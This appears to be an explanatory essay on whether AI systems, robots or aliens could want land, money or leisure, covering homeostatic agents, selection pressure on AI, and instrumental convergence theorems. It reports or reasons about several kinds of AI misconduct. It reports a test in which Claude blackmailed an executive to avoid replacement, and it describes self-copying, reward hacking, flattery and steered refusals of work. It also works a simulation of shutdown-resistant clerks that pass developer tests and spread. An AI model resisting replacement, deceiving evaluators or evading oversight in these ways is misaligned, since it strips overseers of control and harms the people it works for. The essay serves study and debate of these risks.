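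Such agents can also learn to act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modeled, animals received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents learned the same response, and a robot clerk could presumably learn to charge itself before a power cut.

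On Schroeder's reward theory, an agent like this is closer to wanting than one that gets its reward from outside, because its own representation of its state determines what it learns. But its set points are only numbers that a programmer chose, and in a simulation a charge of 2 need not harm the agent.

### Machines that can be harmed

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, proposed building machines that can be harmed and that act to preserve themselves. Engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio asked whose goals these are, and argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal. Their design draws on soft robotics, and the machine would regulate its internal condition as a body does. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the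 next level*, the robot would have to sense threats to its existence and develop feelings to guide its behavior. The claim about feelings is a hypothesis, since a machine could detect damage and respond without feeling anything.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a simple version of this idea in software. They complained that earlier "homeostatic" programs were only instructed to keep certain numbers within a range, and that failing had no effect on the programs themselves. Their own neural network learned to recognize handwritten digits. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise the network's learning rate, which controls how quickly it revises what it has learned, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. After classifying a digit, the network could accept or refuse the digit's effect, so a mistake could damage its ability to learn.

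The researchers then kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen digits, so that a 0 might be labeled "nine". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the vulnerable one. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the vulnerable one continued to improve. The tests used only two sets of simple images, and the researchers did not compare their method with the standard ways of adjusting a learning rate.

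This network is more vulnerable than a program that monitors a number, because its errors can make it worse at its job. But its designers wrote the rule it uses to accept or reject a digit, which is to simulate both choices and pick the one that makes it more accurate on recent examples. Its concern for its own condition therefore still comes from them. Animals didn't choose the concerns they evolved to have either, so an outside origin isn't enough to show that a want doesn't belong to the agent.

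Man and colleagues recognize that robots built to preserve themselves could be dangerous. As a remedy, they suggest giving the robots more feelings so that they can empathize with others.

### Desires without a life

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most leading theories of desire, some artificial agents already have desires. Besides the action theory, they consider representationalism, which they say most philosophers of mind probably support. On the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, a desire is an internal state that has a content, causes behavior and roughly fits our everyday understanding of desires. This definition does not require a metabolism. The agent that planned a Valentine's Day party meets it rather literally, because its files contain an English statement of its goal that helps determine what it does.

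They also imagine an advanced alien species contacting us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. This is a reason not to make consciousness a requirement for desire, but it doesn't show whether life is required, because the aliens would presumably be alive.

Other theories of desire may exclude artificial agents. The pleasure theory would do so if they cannot be conscious. Psychofunctionalism defines desire by the role it plays in human psychology, and language agents may differ too much from us internally to qualify. Critics call this theory chauvinistic because it could exclude intelligent aliens for the same reason.

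The best answer to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini uses Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to pursue something and being genuinely attracted to it. A defender of the living body can grant that the agent is disposed to hold a party but deny that the party appeals to it, or that anything would be worse for the agent if nobody came. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that genuine attraction may only require that the disposition arose in the normal way, through reasoning about how to achieve the agent's basic goals, rather than through something like addiction or habit. But this assumes that the basic goals matter to the agent, and Boden and Heylighen dispute that a goal researchers typed into a file can matter to it.

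This answer preserves the argument from self-maintenance but weakens its conclusion from the claim that a machine has no wants in the behavioral sense to the claim that nothing matters to the machine. An agent to which nothing matters could still pursue money as persistently as a miser. The lack of a living body is therefore better evidence about whether frustrating an AI would be bad for it than about what the AI will do.

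### What follows for land, money and leisure

If the full argument succeeds, the AI clerk does not want land, money or leisure for their own sake. It might still earn money or acquire a plot because a user asked it to, but a salary would not motivate it and a day off would not benefit it. Intelligent life on another planet, by contrast, would have needs, because anything alive has to take in resources and get rid of waste. It could want land that met those needs, but it would want money only if it had someone to trade with.

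A robot with real needs would fall between these cases. If other robots kept occupying its charger, it could have the same reason to guard the charger as a sunbird has to guard its flowers. It could use money to buy electricity. But homeostatic reward turns negative once a need is more than met, so the robot would want enough charge, not as much as possible. It might save money to get through expected power cuts, but it would have no reason to hoard more than that. Its motors might need to cool down, which would give it a reason to rest for a few minutes but not to want longer periods of leisure.

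If the argument fails, a program without a body could want things, but we still would not know which things. Whether it wanted land or money would depend on the goals it acquired in training and on whether property helped it achieve them. Heylighen doubts that property would help, for separate reasons to do with the limits of computation. The program would have little use for rest, but it might still want time for other activities.

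## Where motives come from: natural selection, training and human text

Animals inherit many of their motives from ancestors that natural selection favored. If a language model has preferences, they come from the human writing it learns from and from the developers who train it and decide which versions to keep. Whether a machine or an alien would be greedy may depend more on how its motives arose than on its intelligence.

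### Greed as a product of competition

Writing for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who denies that intelligent agents must become "ruthless conquistadors". Pinker jokes that women are a known example of an advanced intelligence without this defect.

The argument behind the joke is that greed and dominance come from competition to reproduce. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mothers are then ready to mate again sooner. A male that cared for every cub would have fewer of his own, so his kindness would not spread. A machine built to be useful has no such history, so it has no reason to be greedy, however clever it is. But Boudry concedes that women also try to stay alive and resist interference with their goals. Pinker's example therefore shows that an evolved mind can lack a desire for conquest,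 but not that it can lack self-interest.

The lions come from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, who thinks AI systems will go through natural selection too. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires only three conditions:

- Individuals differ from one another.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Some kinds spread faster than others.

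Natural selection can act on AI systems because companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever succeeds. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential systems will probably be selfish.

### Dogs, cats and AI clerks

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Blind selection, in which nobody chooses which animals reproduce, tends to produce selfish ones. When people do choose, the result depends on the traits they want.

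Boudry and Friederich call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated as long as companies decide which models to develop, release and retire. Domestication doesn't make them gentle. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing.

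If employers could choose among many AI clerks, few would buy one that insisted on Sundays off or kept some of the firm's money. This kind of domestication therefore works against a desire for leisure or private wealth, but not necessarily against greed on the employer's behalf.

Boudry and Friederich argue that developers' choices aren't blind just because deep learning systems are hard to understand. They compare developers to breeders, who knew nothing of DNA for most of history. The breeders' ignorance caused accidents, such as potato varieties that turned poisonous, but it didn't favor selfishness.

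A more serious difference is that developers select AI systems for intelligence. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at opening gates, but selecting AI systems for intelligence may make them better at deceiving their developers. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make this argument in a 2026 paper, summarized in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They add that manipulation doesn't require intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

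Boudry answered that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that developers can judge complex systems only by how they behave, and so may miss rare failures. If an AI clerk stole from its employer once in every 100,000 jobs, a test of 10,000 jobs would have about a 90% chance of finding no thefts, but a million jobs would include about ten.

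Developers may also be handing over some of the work of developing new AI systems to AI. Estep reports in *Instrumental succession* (2026) that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems in charge of their own development would plan it, so selection still wouldn't be blind. That seems right, but the systems would plan according to their own motives. If they already wanted more computing power for themselves, they could design successors that wanted it too.

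### Selection that nobody intends

Hendrycks thinks competition among developers will weaken their control over what they select. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and a rival tells its own system not to get caught. The rival's system has more options, so it will generally earn more, and other companies may feel forced to copy it. Customers will also more readily switch off a system that is easy to remove than one that runs half their business.

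An invented example shows how such a trait could spread. A developer runs 1,000 AI clerks. Most are easy to remove, but 20 habitually make themselves hard to remove. The developer's yearly test can detect this habit in ten of the 20, but the other ten behave well whenever they are tested. Each year, customers switch off half of the easy-to-remove clerks and a tenth of the hard-to-remove ones. The developer then uses the test to remove 60% of the surviving clerks whose habit it can detect. Finally, the developer copies the remaining clerks until there are 1,000 again, keeping the share of each type the same.

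| Year | Easy to remove | Hard to remove, detectable | Hard to remove, undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 837 | 2 | 161 |
| 10 | 215 | 0 | 785 |

The test works on the clerks it can detect, but the ones it can't detect still take over. Müller and his coauthors warn that unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favors whatever escapes that control. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way.

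The example assumes that some clerks can already hide the habit and that the developer never improves the test. Boudry and Friederich question both assumptions. An AI that hides its selfishness from its developers must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. For selection to build up selfishness gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without developers responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

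They also point out that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer, with help from regulation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed the airline's security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers care about safety because a crash would harm them. An employer might profit from a clerk that cheated other people, so customer demand alone would not remove that fault.

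Even if Hendrycks is right about which systems will spread, they might not want anything. He calls behavior selfish if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends this. He says an AI that takes over a person's job is often selfish in this sense. A word processor that is hard to uninstall may outlast its competitors without any desire to survive.

Estep doubts that AI development has much in common with natural selection, because it has few or none of the usual conditions, such as large populations, generations that die and a regular supply of new variations. He thinks the companies that control AI systems already pursue money, energy and computing power on the systems' behalf. A model could therefore end up with enormous resources even if only its owners were greedy.

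Both sides agree that if AI systems began to reproduce without human control, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) contrasts "breeder scenarios", in which humans choose what gets copied, with "ecosystem scenarios", in which nobody does. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners build more of their kind. Boudry and Friederich accept that such a contest would probably produce machines with these traits.

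Müller and his coauthors cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. Evolution would also require the copies to differ in ways that affected how well they spread. If that happened, programs might come to compete for computing time and for money to pay for it. A liking for rest would still be a disadvantage, since a program that paused for no reason would fall behind those that kept copying themselves.

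### Goals that training produces by accident

Training can also give a system goals that nobody chose, even without competition between systems. Heylighen describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. He compares it to teaching to the test, where a school raises its exam results without improving its pupils' understanding.

According to Hendrycks, people can reward a language model only for answers they believe are true. When they are wrong, they reward the model for agreeing with them, so it may learn to flatter. It may also learn to look useful instead of being useful.

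Such accidents weaken the comparison with domestication, because a breeder's intentions don't fully determine the result. Hidden selfishness could also start with them, without natural selection. Boudry and Friederich allow for such cases but set them aside as a different kind of danger.

However, accidental goals are not especially likely to resemble human ones. They come from whatever training happened to reward, which for an assistant is mostly finishing tasks and pleasing people. The AI clerk might come to want approval for its own sake, or to see every form filled in. It could come to love money if its trainers scored it on profit, for the reason Marklund and colleagues give, but few trainers would reward it for owning land or taking a day off.

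### Life that evolved elsewhere

Intelligent aliens would probably share more of our motives than a machine would. Boudry and Friederich argue that alien life almost certainly began with natural selection, the only known natural process that can produce complex working organisms. If the aliens we met were machines, their makers, or their makers' makers, would have evolved. Natural selection is competitive and favors altruism only in special conditions, so Boudry and Friederich think aliens could plausibly share some of our selfishness and hunger for power.

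The argument supports self-interest more strongly than any particular human want. Bees die defending their hive, which natural selection can favor because the hive contains their relatives. Intelligent aliens with a similar way of life might defend their colony's territory fiercely and have no idea of private wealth. If their food drifted unpredictably through an ocean, they might not defend territory at all. They would probably need rest if their bodies tired, but that would not make them want leisure.

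Aliens advanced enough to travel between stars may also have changed the motives they evolved with. Boudry and Friederich note that humans in rich countries have largely escaped the high birth and death rates that drive natural selection, and they expect intelligent beings to take increasing control of their own evolution.

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that aliens would resemble us in another way, because every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. In his view, a problem-solver needs the idea of a thing to manage space and materials, and the idea of a goal to manage its time. Intelligent aliens would also need methods for allocating scarce resources and enough self-awareness to look after their own welfare.

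He also thought that evolving minds would keep finding the same simple ideas, because those ideas have no simple alternatives. He and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the first few thousand of the simplest possible computer programs. Many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

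Arithmetic leaves little room for variation. If someone decides that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must equal 0, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. Such a system is useless for keeping track of objects, because adding objects can make the total smaller. Minsky concluded that anything resembling arithmetic must be either arithmetic or vastly more complicated, so aliens would count as we do.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak". Arithmetic is the only idea he examined in detail, and he accepted that complicated ideas can take many forms. He also thought the argument might apply only to the early stages of a mind's development, when it is still concerned with survival. The experiment has a further weakness, because the notation used to write programs partly determines which ones count as simplest.

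The main problem with applying Minsky's argument to motives is that it concerns shared ideas. He suggested that humans and aliens might share enough simple concepts to discuss trade, but an alien could understand prices perfectly and still want nothing that we sell. Because time and materials are limited, as he argued, any mind has a reason to use them efficiently, which might lead it to seek land or something like money as a means to other ends. Those limits don't give it a reason to value land or money for their own sake, or to enjoy being idle.

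### Wants learned from people

A language model could also get motives from a third source, the writing of people whose ancestors competed for food, even though it has no such ancestors itself. Estep compares the training text, which passes on its writers' values and habits, to a genome, which passes on wants that helped our ancestors reproduce. Unlike genes, text can also pass on what people learned during their lives. Estep adds that a model reflects ways of writing in proportion to how often people use them. Common wants, such as a pay raise or a holiday, should therefore influence the model more than rare ones.

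Training on human text could undo some of the effects of selecting for usefulness. Developers would never deliberately build an AI clerk that wanted time off, but they train it on the complaints of millions of office workers. Later training can make the model less likely to repeat those complaints, but Boudry doubts that it can remove everything the model has learned about how people lie and manipulate.

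Imitation may also explain some apparent signs of a will to survive. In one test, Claude managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it. It also found evidence that he was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the replacement. Boudry thinks Claude was continuing a familiar kind of story, since every detail of the scenario pointed toward blackmail. Estep also thinks mimicry explains such cases better than a new drive that the model developed for itself. But the explanation may not matter to someone who receives such a threat, and Boudry himself thinks the capacity for such role-play is reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts.

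### How a model represents what it prefers

A model that can play characters with different wants might represent each character's preferences separately or use some of the same mechanisms for all of them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, two models whose internal activity anyone can inspect.

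They repeatedly offered each model two tasks and had it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included math problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. From these choices, they calculated a score for each task, with higher scores for tasks the model preferred. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a task's score from the model's internal activity as it finishes reading the task:

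predicted score = w · x + b

Here x is a long list of numbers that records the activity, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose x has only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. A task with activity (3, 1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and one with activity (1, 2) scores 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

The researchers can also use the weights to try to change a choice, which is called steering. If they subtract w from the activity for the first task, it becomes (1, 2), and if they add w to the activity for the second, it becomes (3, 1), so the scores switch places. If the model's choice switches too, then activity in this direction affects the choice as well as predicting it.

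The probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured scores on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. They were more accurate than predictions from a program that analyzed only the text of the tasks. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by pushing two tasks in opposite directions, the chance that it chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which way they pushed that task. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

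To test whether the probe tracked preferences or only the content of the tasks, Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character. The probe normally scored harmful answers an average of 4.52 lower than harmless ones. With the evil character, it scored them 1.15 higher. The program that analyzed only text still rated them lower. On Qwen, the probe's gap narrowed but did not reverse.

A probe trained on Gemma's ordinary assistant also partly predicted other characters' preferences. The evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences should have had a slightly negative correlation with the evil character's. The actual correlation was 0.24. That is still a weak prediction, accounting for about 6% of the variation in the evil character's scores, so the characters seem to share only part of the mechanism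 behind their preferences.

Steering with the assistant's weights carried over more strongly, moving the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to about 95% across six characters. It could make the evil character choose helpful tasks, which counts against the idea that steering merely made Gemma follow its instructions more closely. Steering also affected more than choices between tasks, since the ordinary assistant sometimes turned down work as beneath it when Gilg and colleagues pushed it far enough in the positive direction.

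Steering did not have a comparable effect on Qwen, and a probe trained on its ordinary assistant predicted almost nothing about a sadistic character that the researchers had created by further training, not instructions. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, a probe did have some predictive power for characters that developers had created in the same way. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a smaller model may have to use the same machinery for different characters, while a larger one can use separate machinery for each. If so, it is unclear how much of this sharing happens in the most capable models.

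The characters show how easily text can create a motive. One paragraph described a strategist obsessed with influence and control, and another an AI called Aura that believed it had experiences and felt diminished by routine formatting. Gemma made similar choices when it played Aura and when it played a poet. But all the choices were between tasks, so they don't show how much any of these characters would value land, money or time off.

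### Whether a copied want is a want

A want can be real even if it came from outside. Estep may be right about where a model's behavior came from when he calls it mimicry, but that origin doesn't rule out real wants.

A better reason for doubt is that an actor can portray a miser without wanting money. We can tell because the actor returns the coins after the performance, and because other wants, such as applause or a wage, explain the acting. A language model may have no such wants apart from those of the characters it plays. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of underlying preferences shared by all the characters, though their methods may have missed them. If the model has no separate wants, the comparison with an actor gives us less reason to dismiss what the characters want.

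On the action theory of desire, a want copied from humans is real if it reliably guides what the agent does. If an instruction makes an AI clerk consistently choose shorter tasks, the clerk plausibly wants shorter tasks, but only until the instruction is deleted. A preference from training, like the taste for spreadsheets that Kimi-K2.6 learned from stories, can reappear in every new conversation, so it is the best candidate for a lasting want.

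On the pleasure theory, the answer also depends on whether the clerk can feel anything. Gilg and colleagues say their experiments did not test for consciousness, and they don't conclude that language models have good or bad experiences. A model trained on people's descriptions of pleasure would write convincingly about it whether or not it felt any, so what the clerk says about its feelings is weak evidence.

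A model trained on human text can also copy a want without the need that gave rise to it. People want a week at the beach because they get tired, enjoy swimming and miss their families. A model could learn to prefer the holiday without having any of those reasons. Its want would then be more like that of a miser who wants money for its own sake, and giving it a rest would not satisfy any need.

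## Whether any goal gives a mind reason to want land and money

Even a mind that did not evolve, has no living body and does not copy people could want land or money if owning them helped with almost any goal. The argument that it would want them is that minds could have nearly any final goal, but minds with very different final goals should still want some of the same things as means to those goals.

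### The range of possible minds

Old science fiction magazines sometimes showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress on the cover. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky points out that a creature with a different evolutionary history would be very unlikely to find a human woman attractive. The artists probably never thought about what the monster would like. They treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking. People can easily make the same mistake about wealth by assuming that a machine clever enough to take a pile of gold would want to, because the gold looks desirable to humans.

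*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) explains why our intuitions are a poor guide to what other minds would want. The brains of the political thinker Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would have looked nearly identical, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. They seem very different to us only because we are used to comparing humans with other humans. Bostrom would not be surprised if an alien shared some of our motives, such as avoiding injury or saving energy, because it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about these things at all. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on an island or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

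Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The name compares intelligence and goals to the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis implies nothing about its position on the other. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind that may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

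Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent mind could discover what is really worth wanting and still not want it. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act would support this, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this attitude irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, and might arrange to have all his painful operations on Tuesdays.

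If the thesis is right, intelligence alone would neither make a mind want land, money or leisure for their own sake nor prevent it from wanting them. A highly intelligent mind could want to hoard money or to count grains of sand. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and some may be much more common than others. Bostrom notes, for example, that a detailed digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the original.

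Heylighen denies that the thesis applies to language models, because they learn facts and values together from the same texts. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn it. This is a good reason to expect a model's values to start out close to human ones, but it doesn't rule out the same abilities serving other goals. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, its preferences changed a great deal, while its abilities presumably did not.

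### Why a chess robot would want money

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. His best-known example is a robot that wants only to play chess. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) predicts that such a robot would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while off. It would also want space, time, energy and matter, because more of these would help with almost any goal. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot wants money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so its harmless-looking goal gives it a motive to rob banks.

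Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return but feel no urge to do it. Similarly, the chess robot would want money without craving it.

Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some things would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Besides resources, he lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking and better technology. Information is often useful too, though an agent could seek it without being curious.

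### Land, money and leisure as means

The argument applies well to land if "land" means space, energy and raw materials. A data center takes up space and needs electricity. But the chess robot would value land differently from a human, and might prefer a sunny desert to a garden.

Bostrom thinks a very advanced machine could want an enormous amount of space. If it could build probes that copied themselves, it could gradually settle much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defenses, or computers to plan how best to use the planet. However, Bostrom accepts that an agent without such technology may find that more resources aren't worth the investment, and that a latecomer may find everything already taken. An ordinary AI clerk is closer to these agents than to the very advanced machine.

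Money, unlike land, is useful only where others accept it. The chess robot can use money because people sell chess books. A machine that controlled the whole planet would have nobody to buy from, so money would be useless to it. In a human economy, though, money may be more useful to a clerk than land, because money can buy computing time, electricity or human help. Anyone who offers to pay a language model assumes it has something to spend the money on. A mind that depended on money would have a reason to keep its suppliers in business.

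Rest has no such general use. An hour of doing nothing doesn't help a machine win chess games or compute digits of pi. A machine might stay idle to save energy, reduce wear or wait for cheaper electricity at night, but then being idle helps it do its job. Free time for another activity is more useful. If the clerk had a goal that its job didn't serve, it would have a reason to want time off to work toward that goal.

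### Counting the goals

A mind could have a reason to want land even if its goal had nothing to do with owning land. Suppose, for example, that the AI clerk must either lease a plot or buy one. The lease allows only a warehouse, while the plot for sale could hold a server hall, a solar farm or a workshop. We know only that the clerk's goal ranks the four buildings from best to worst.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings. The warehouse comes first in six of them, and one of the other buildings comes first in the remaining 18. So if we pick a ranking at random, there is a 75% chance that the clerk does better by buying. If the plot for sale had nine possible uses instead of three, the chance would be 90%.

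This assumes that buying is no more expensive than leasing. To include a difference in price, we need to know how much the clerk values each building as well as the order. Suppose each building's value is a random number between 0 and 1, and buying has an extra cost of c on the same scale. The share of goals that favor buying is then:

(1 − c) − (1 − c⁴)/4

| Extra cost of buying | Share of goals that favor buying |
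|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

Keeping three uses open has no advantage if it brings an extra loss equal to a quarter of the gap between the worst and best possible buildings. More options are nearly always worth having if they require no sacrifice, but a mind with a random goal would often refuse to give up much for them.

### What the theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. To find out what most goals favor, they took any assignment of rewards to states and considered every way of shuffling those rewards. In the clerk's case, this gives the 24 rankings.

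Turner and colleagues proved a result about two actions that lead to separate groups of states, where one group contains a copy of the other's options. At least as many of the shuffled goals favor the action with more options as favor the other. In the clerk's choice, a ranking that puts the warehouse first favors the lease, and swapping the warehouse with the solar farm produces a ranking that favors buying. Each ranking that favors the lease can be matched in this way with a different ranking that favors buying, so the first kind can never outnumber the second.

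They applied a version of this result to being shut down, which they represent as a state the agent can never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck at "game over", while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. If an agent cares about its long-run average reward, most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score, therefore favor staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthened "at least half" to "at least three-quarters" for a small example. They suggest that perhaps only one in a million ways of assigning rewards would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also extended the work to agents that do not choose optimally.

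In the 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their theorems assume an agent that follows an optimal policy in a finite world whose state it can fully observe, and real agents rarely meet any of these conditions. The theorems also weight every shuffled goal equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good goals. Turner later argued that training a network with a reward doesn't by itself make the network value the reward, so a result about reward functions may not describe what a trained system wants.

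The theorem implies little about whether an agent would stay busy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the center of a room. Most reward functions would not make it stay there forever, because it could go to many other places, but it might stay forever in one of those. In their simplest examples, an optimal agent goes to the state it values most and remains there. If the clerk values only having a solar farm, it may have nothing left to do once the farm is built.

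### Useful but not pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom is too quick to infer that an agent will do something from the fact that it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI system with several goals might refrain from harmful actions for similar reasons. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. The refusal is only a stated preference, and the model had nothing to gain, but it shows that a model can weigh an instruction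 against other values.

Thorstad also distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to rule the world. He hopes to receive a monthly salary, but he thinks most people would find world domination unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that countries can seek power without trying to destroy all their rivals. Some goals give an agent no reason to want more than it has. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

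Thorstad also objects to the method of counting. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, but then the number of states doesn't matter, and shutdown being only one state is no longer a reason to expect agents to avoid it.

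The same problem affects the clerk's choice of plots. If the lease allowed nine colors of warehouse and we counted each color as a separate outcome, nine of the 12 outcomes would require the lease, making it the better choice for 75% of goals. This objection seems right, and it makes the exact percentages nearly meaningless. It weakens the basic case for resources less, because we know electricity is useful from how machines work, not from counting outcomes.

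In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by asking how a rational agent would behave if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires. It would also be somewhat biased toward early choices that allow more choices later, because more plans begin that way. These biases can conflict, since plans for gaining power often keep many choices open but leave more to chance. Gallow says he has no idea which bias would win in a particular decision. For example, buying a plot of land with three possible uses would look better because it keeps those choices open, but worse if the local council might forbid all three.

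Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, and with what probabilities. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same possibilities and more. The agent is practically certain to choose it if it improves the agent's prospects in every direction. Suppose the clerk can give any outcome it picks a 60% chance of happening, with the remaining 40% split equally among the other outcomes, and money would raise the 60% to 70%. Then the clerk would want the money whatever its goal, as long as it preferred some outcomes to others. Tarsney warns that treating money as useful for every possible end involves "quite a bit of idealization".

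Most real choices involve giving something up, and Tarsney proves that they can't always be ranked by how much power they give without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the clerk can sign only one of two contracts. The insurance contract lets the clerk rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The promotion contract lets the clerk choose one outcome to have a 50% chance and leaves each of the others with about 17%. The table shows the clerk's best chance of an outcome it likes.

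| What the clerk likes | With insurance | With promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome except one | 100% | 83% |
| Only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the worst outcome, and one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. We can't predict which contract the clerk will sign just from knowing that it is intelligent and has a goal. The same is probably true of many choices between owning land, holding cash and keeping a steady job.

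Tarsney expects the thesis to be most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power would help achieve almost any goal. It would be less useful in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and usually means giving up "a quiet, carefree, private life". Gathering land and money could therefore be a poor plan for a mind that wanted leisure for its own sake.

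Other critics question the reasoning behind convergence. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not support its alarming conclusions. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about means does not require an agent to keep its present goals. That could weaken the case for saving, because an agent has less use for money set aside for a project it may abandon.

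### Too many possibilities

Heylighen objects that no machine could be the kind of planner these arguments describe, one that judges every possible step by its effect on one fixed goal. Even in chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. This is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has no fixed list of moves. The difficulty of deciding what to consider when it is impossible to consider everything is known as the frame problem.

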